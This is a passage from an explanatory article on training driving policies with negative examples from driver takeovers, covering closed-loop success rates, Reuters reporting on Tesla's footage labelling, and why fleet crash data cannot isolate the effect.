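Here $s$ is the score of the recorded trajectory and $\bar{s}$ is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded trajectory scores one point above $\bar{s}$ and 0.31 if it scores one point below.

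This label is fairly crude. Each trajectory covers six seconds, so one that begins half a second before the takeover is almost entirely the driver's correction, yet the loss penalizes it just like one that is almost entirely the system's mistake. The scorer has to learn from many recordings which part was bad.

Ren and colleagues tested the updated policies in closed loop on 3D reconstructions of other takeover scenes. A run succeeded if the policy produced valid plans and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb. The table gives the success rates across 587 scenes and for three of the five categories.

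| Training | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Unprotected left turn | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 70.87% | 86.94% | 42.55% | 40.82% |
| Direct imitation of the recordings | 75.30% | 84.90% | 63.83% | 38.78% |
| Full method | 81.60% | 92.65% | 72.34% | 51.02% |

Imitating the recordings alone improved driving, which is further evidence that recovery examples help. But the policy trained this way did slightly worse than the deployed policy when another car cut in. The difference is only about five scenes and may be chance, though it would also fit with the policy having copied late reactions.

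A separate comparison measured the effect of the negative signal, a loss that penalizes the trajectories recorded before takeovers. The method succeeded in 77.16% of 591 scenes without this loss and 81.39% with it, a difference of 25 scenes. Both versions used the same recordings and could replace the targets, so the improvement didn't come from additional driving data.

Ren and colleagues also tried a pairwise preference loss modelled on TakeAD's. The policy trained with it succeeded in 76.31% of scenes, slightly fewer than the policy trained without a negative signal. The loss treats the recorded trajectory as the preferred one, which is reasonable when a perfect expert takes over but less so when a human driver reacts late.

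Part of the 4.2-point gain from the negative signal could be luck, because Ren and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. Small changes to the method also had effects of a similar size. The success rate was 81.48% with three altered versions of each proposal but 78.62% with five, and using three early corrections instead of five lowered it to 75.93%.

The surrounding traffic also follows its recorded path and doesn't react to the car. All the test scenes come from takeover logs, so they can't show whether the update made ordinary driving worse. Navigation was the most common problem in the logs, but the test checks for collisions and not for missed turns.

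The final policy learns only by imitation, like Da Col and colleagues' student. The negative feedback trains the scorer, which chooses better targets for the policy to copy.

### What companies do with this footage

Tesla has people label good and bad driving. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) on 28 May, hundreds of workers in Utah review video from cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. The footage includes collisions with animals, more routine accidents and near misses with children. The workers label incidents and refer problems to engineers.

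Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former Tesla engineer. Three employees described a team, nicknamed the "trauma team", that focused on near misses with pedestrians. Two people said they had seen drivers take over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing. Reuters did not view the videos, and Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

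These accounts show that Tesla collects and labels unsafe driving, but they don't establish that it trains policies with negative examples. Engineers could delete a clip labeled "bad driving" from the training data, turn it into a test, or use it to search for recordings of drivers who handled the same situation well. They could also use the label as negative feedback, which is the only one of these uses that would count as training on unsafe actions.

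Former employees also told Reuters that staff spent long hours mapping routes and training the software on specific hazards before public events. Although targeted, this training may consist largely of labelled roads and good demonstrations. Jacobs's *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* summarises the work as collecting video from particular routes and labelling lane markings, kerbs and traffic signals.

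Company priorities affect which faults lead to a correction. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) reports that engineers and managers treated speeding as a low-priority issue. If nobody treats speeding as a fault, recordings of it can stay in the training data as ordinary demonstrations, even if many labellers notice it.

In Waymo's published research, large imitation models learned only from human driving, while BC-SAC also learned from a collision penalty. Neither study shows exactly how Waymo trains the software in its commercial cars.

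Patrikar and colleagues, most of them affiliated with NVIDIA, write that learned driving systems train mostly on incident-free data. This describes the field in general, not NVIDIA's own products. The work with Motional and Changan shows that some developers also keep data on their cars' failures and experiment with it. Ren and colleagues present their method as a practical way to update production vehicles, but they don't say that any car on the road already uses the result.

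### Why fleet records can't isolate the effect

To find out whether negative examples reduce crashes, a company has to compare two versions of its software that differ only in those examples. If it just collects millions of takeovers, releases a new version and sees fewer crashes, it can't tell what caused the drop, because the new version may also have more good driving in its training data, a larger network, better object detection or new hand-written rules.

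The cars also don't drive in comparable conditions. Jacobs notes that drivers choose when to use FSD and often switch it off in harder situations. If an update makes drivers more confident, they may leave the system on in heavy traffic, and its crash rate could rise even if the software has improved. An update that makes them nervous could lower the crash rate even if the software has gotten worse.

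A driver who takes over can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so a supervised car's crash record reflects the driver and the software together. Takeover counts avoid part of this problem, but they also include takeovers made because the car missed a turn, because the driver was impatient, or for no good reason.

Even the published crash figures can be hard to interpret. Reuters found that Tesla had counted only its crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with a federal rate for all crashes that required a tow truck. This inflated its claimed safety by a factor of three. According to Jacobs, Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active or was switched off in the previous five seconds, whereas the federal standard uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a dangerous situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's figure doesn't include the crash.

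A company could properly test the effect of negative examples by training two versions of a policy that differ only in those examples and assigning them to cars at random. Measuring the effect on crashes would take a lot of driving. Suppose the negative examples reduce crashes by 10%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the group without them needs about 760 crashes. At one crash per million kilometres, each group would have to drive 760 million kilometres. If drivers took over once every 100 kilometres, a 10% reduction in takeovers would reach the same threshold after 76,000 kilometres per group, but some of that reduction might come from fewer missed turns rather than safer driving.
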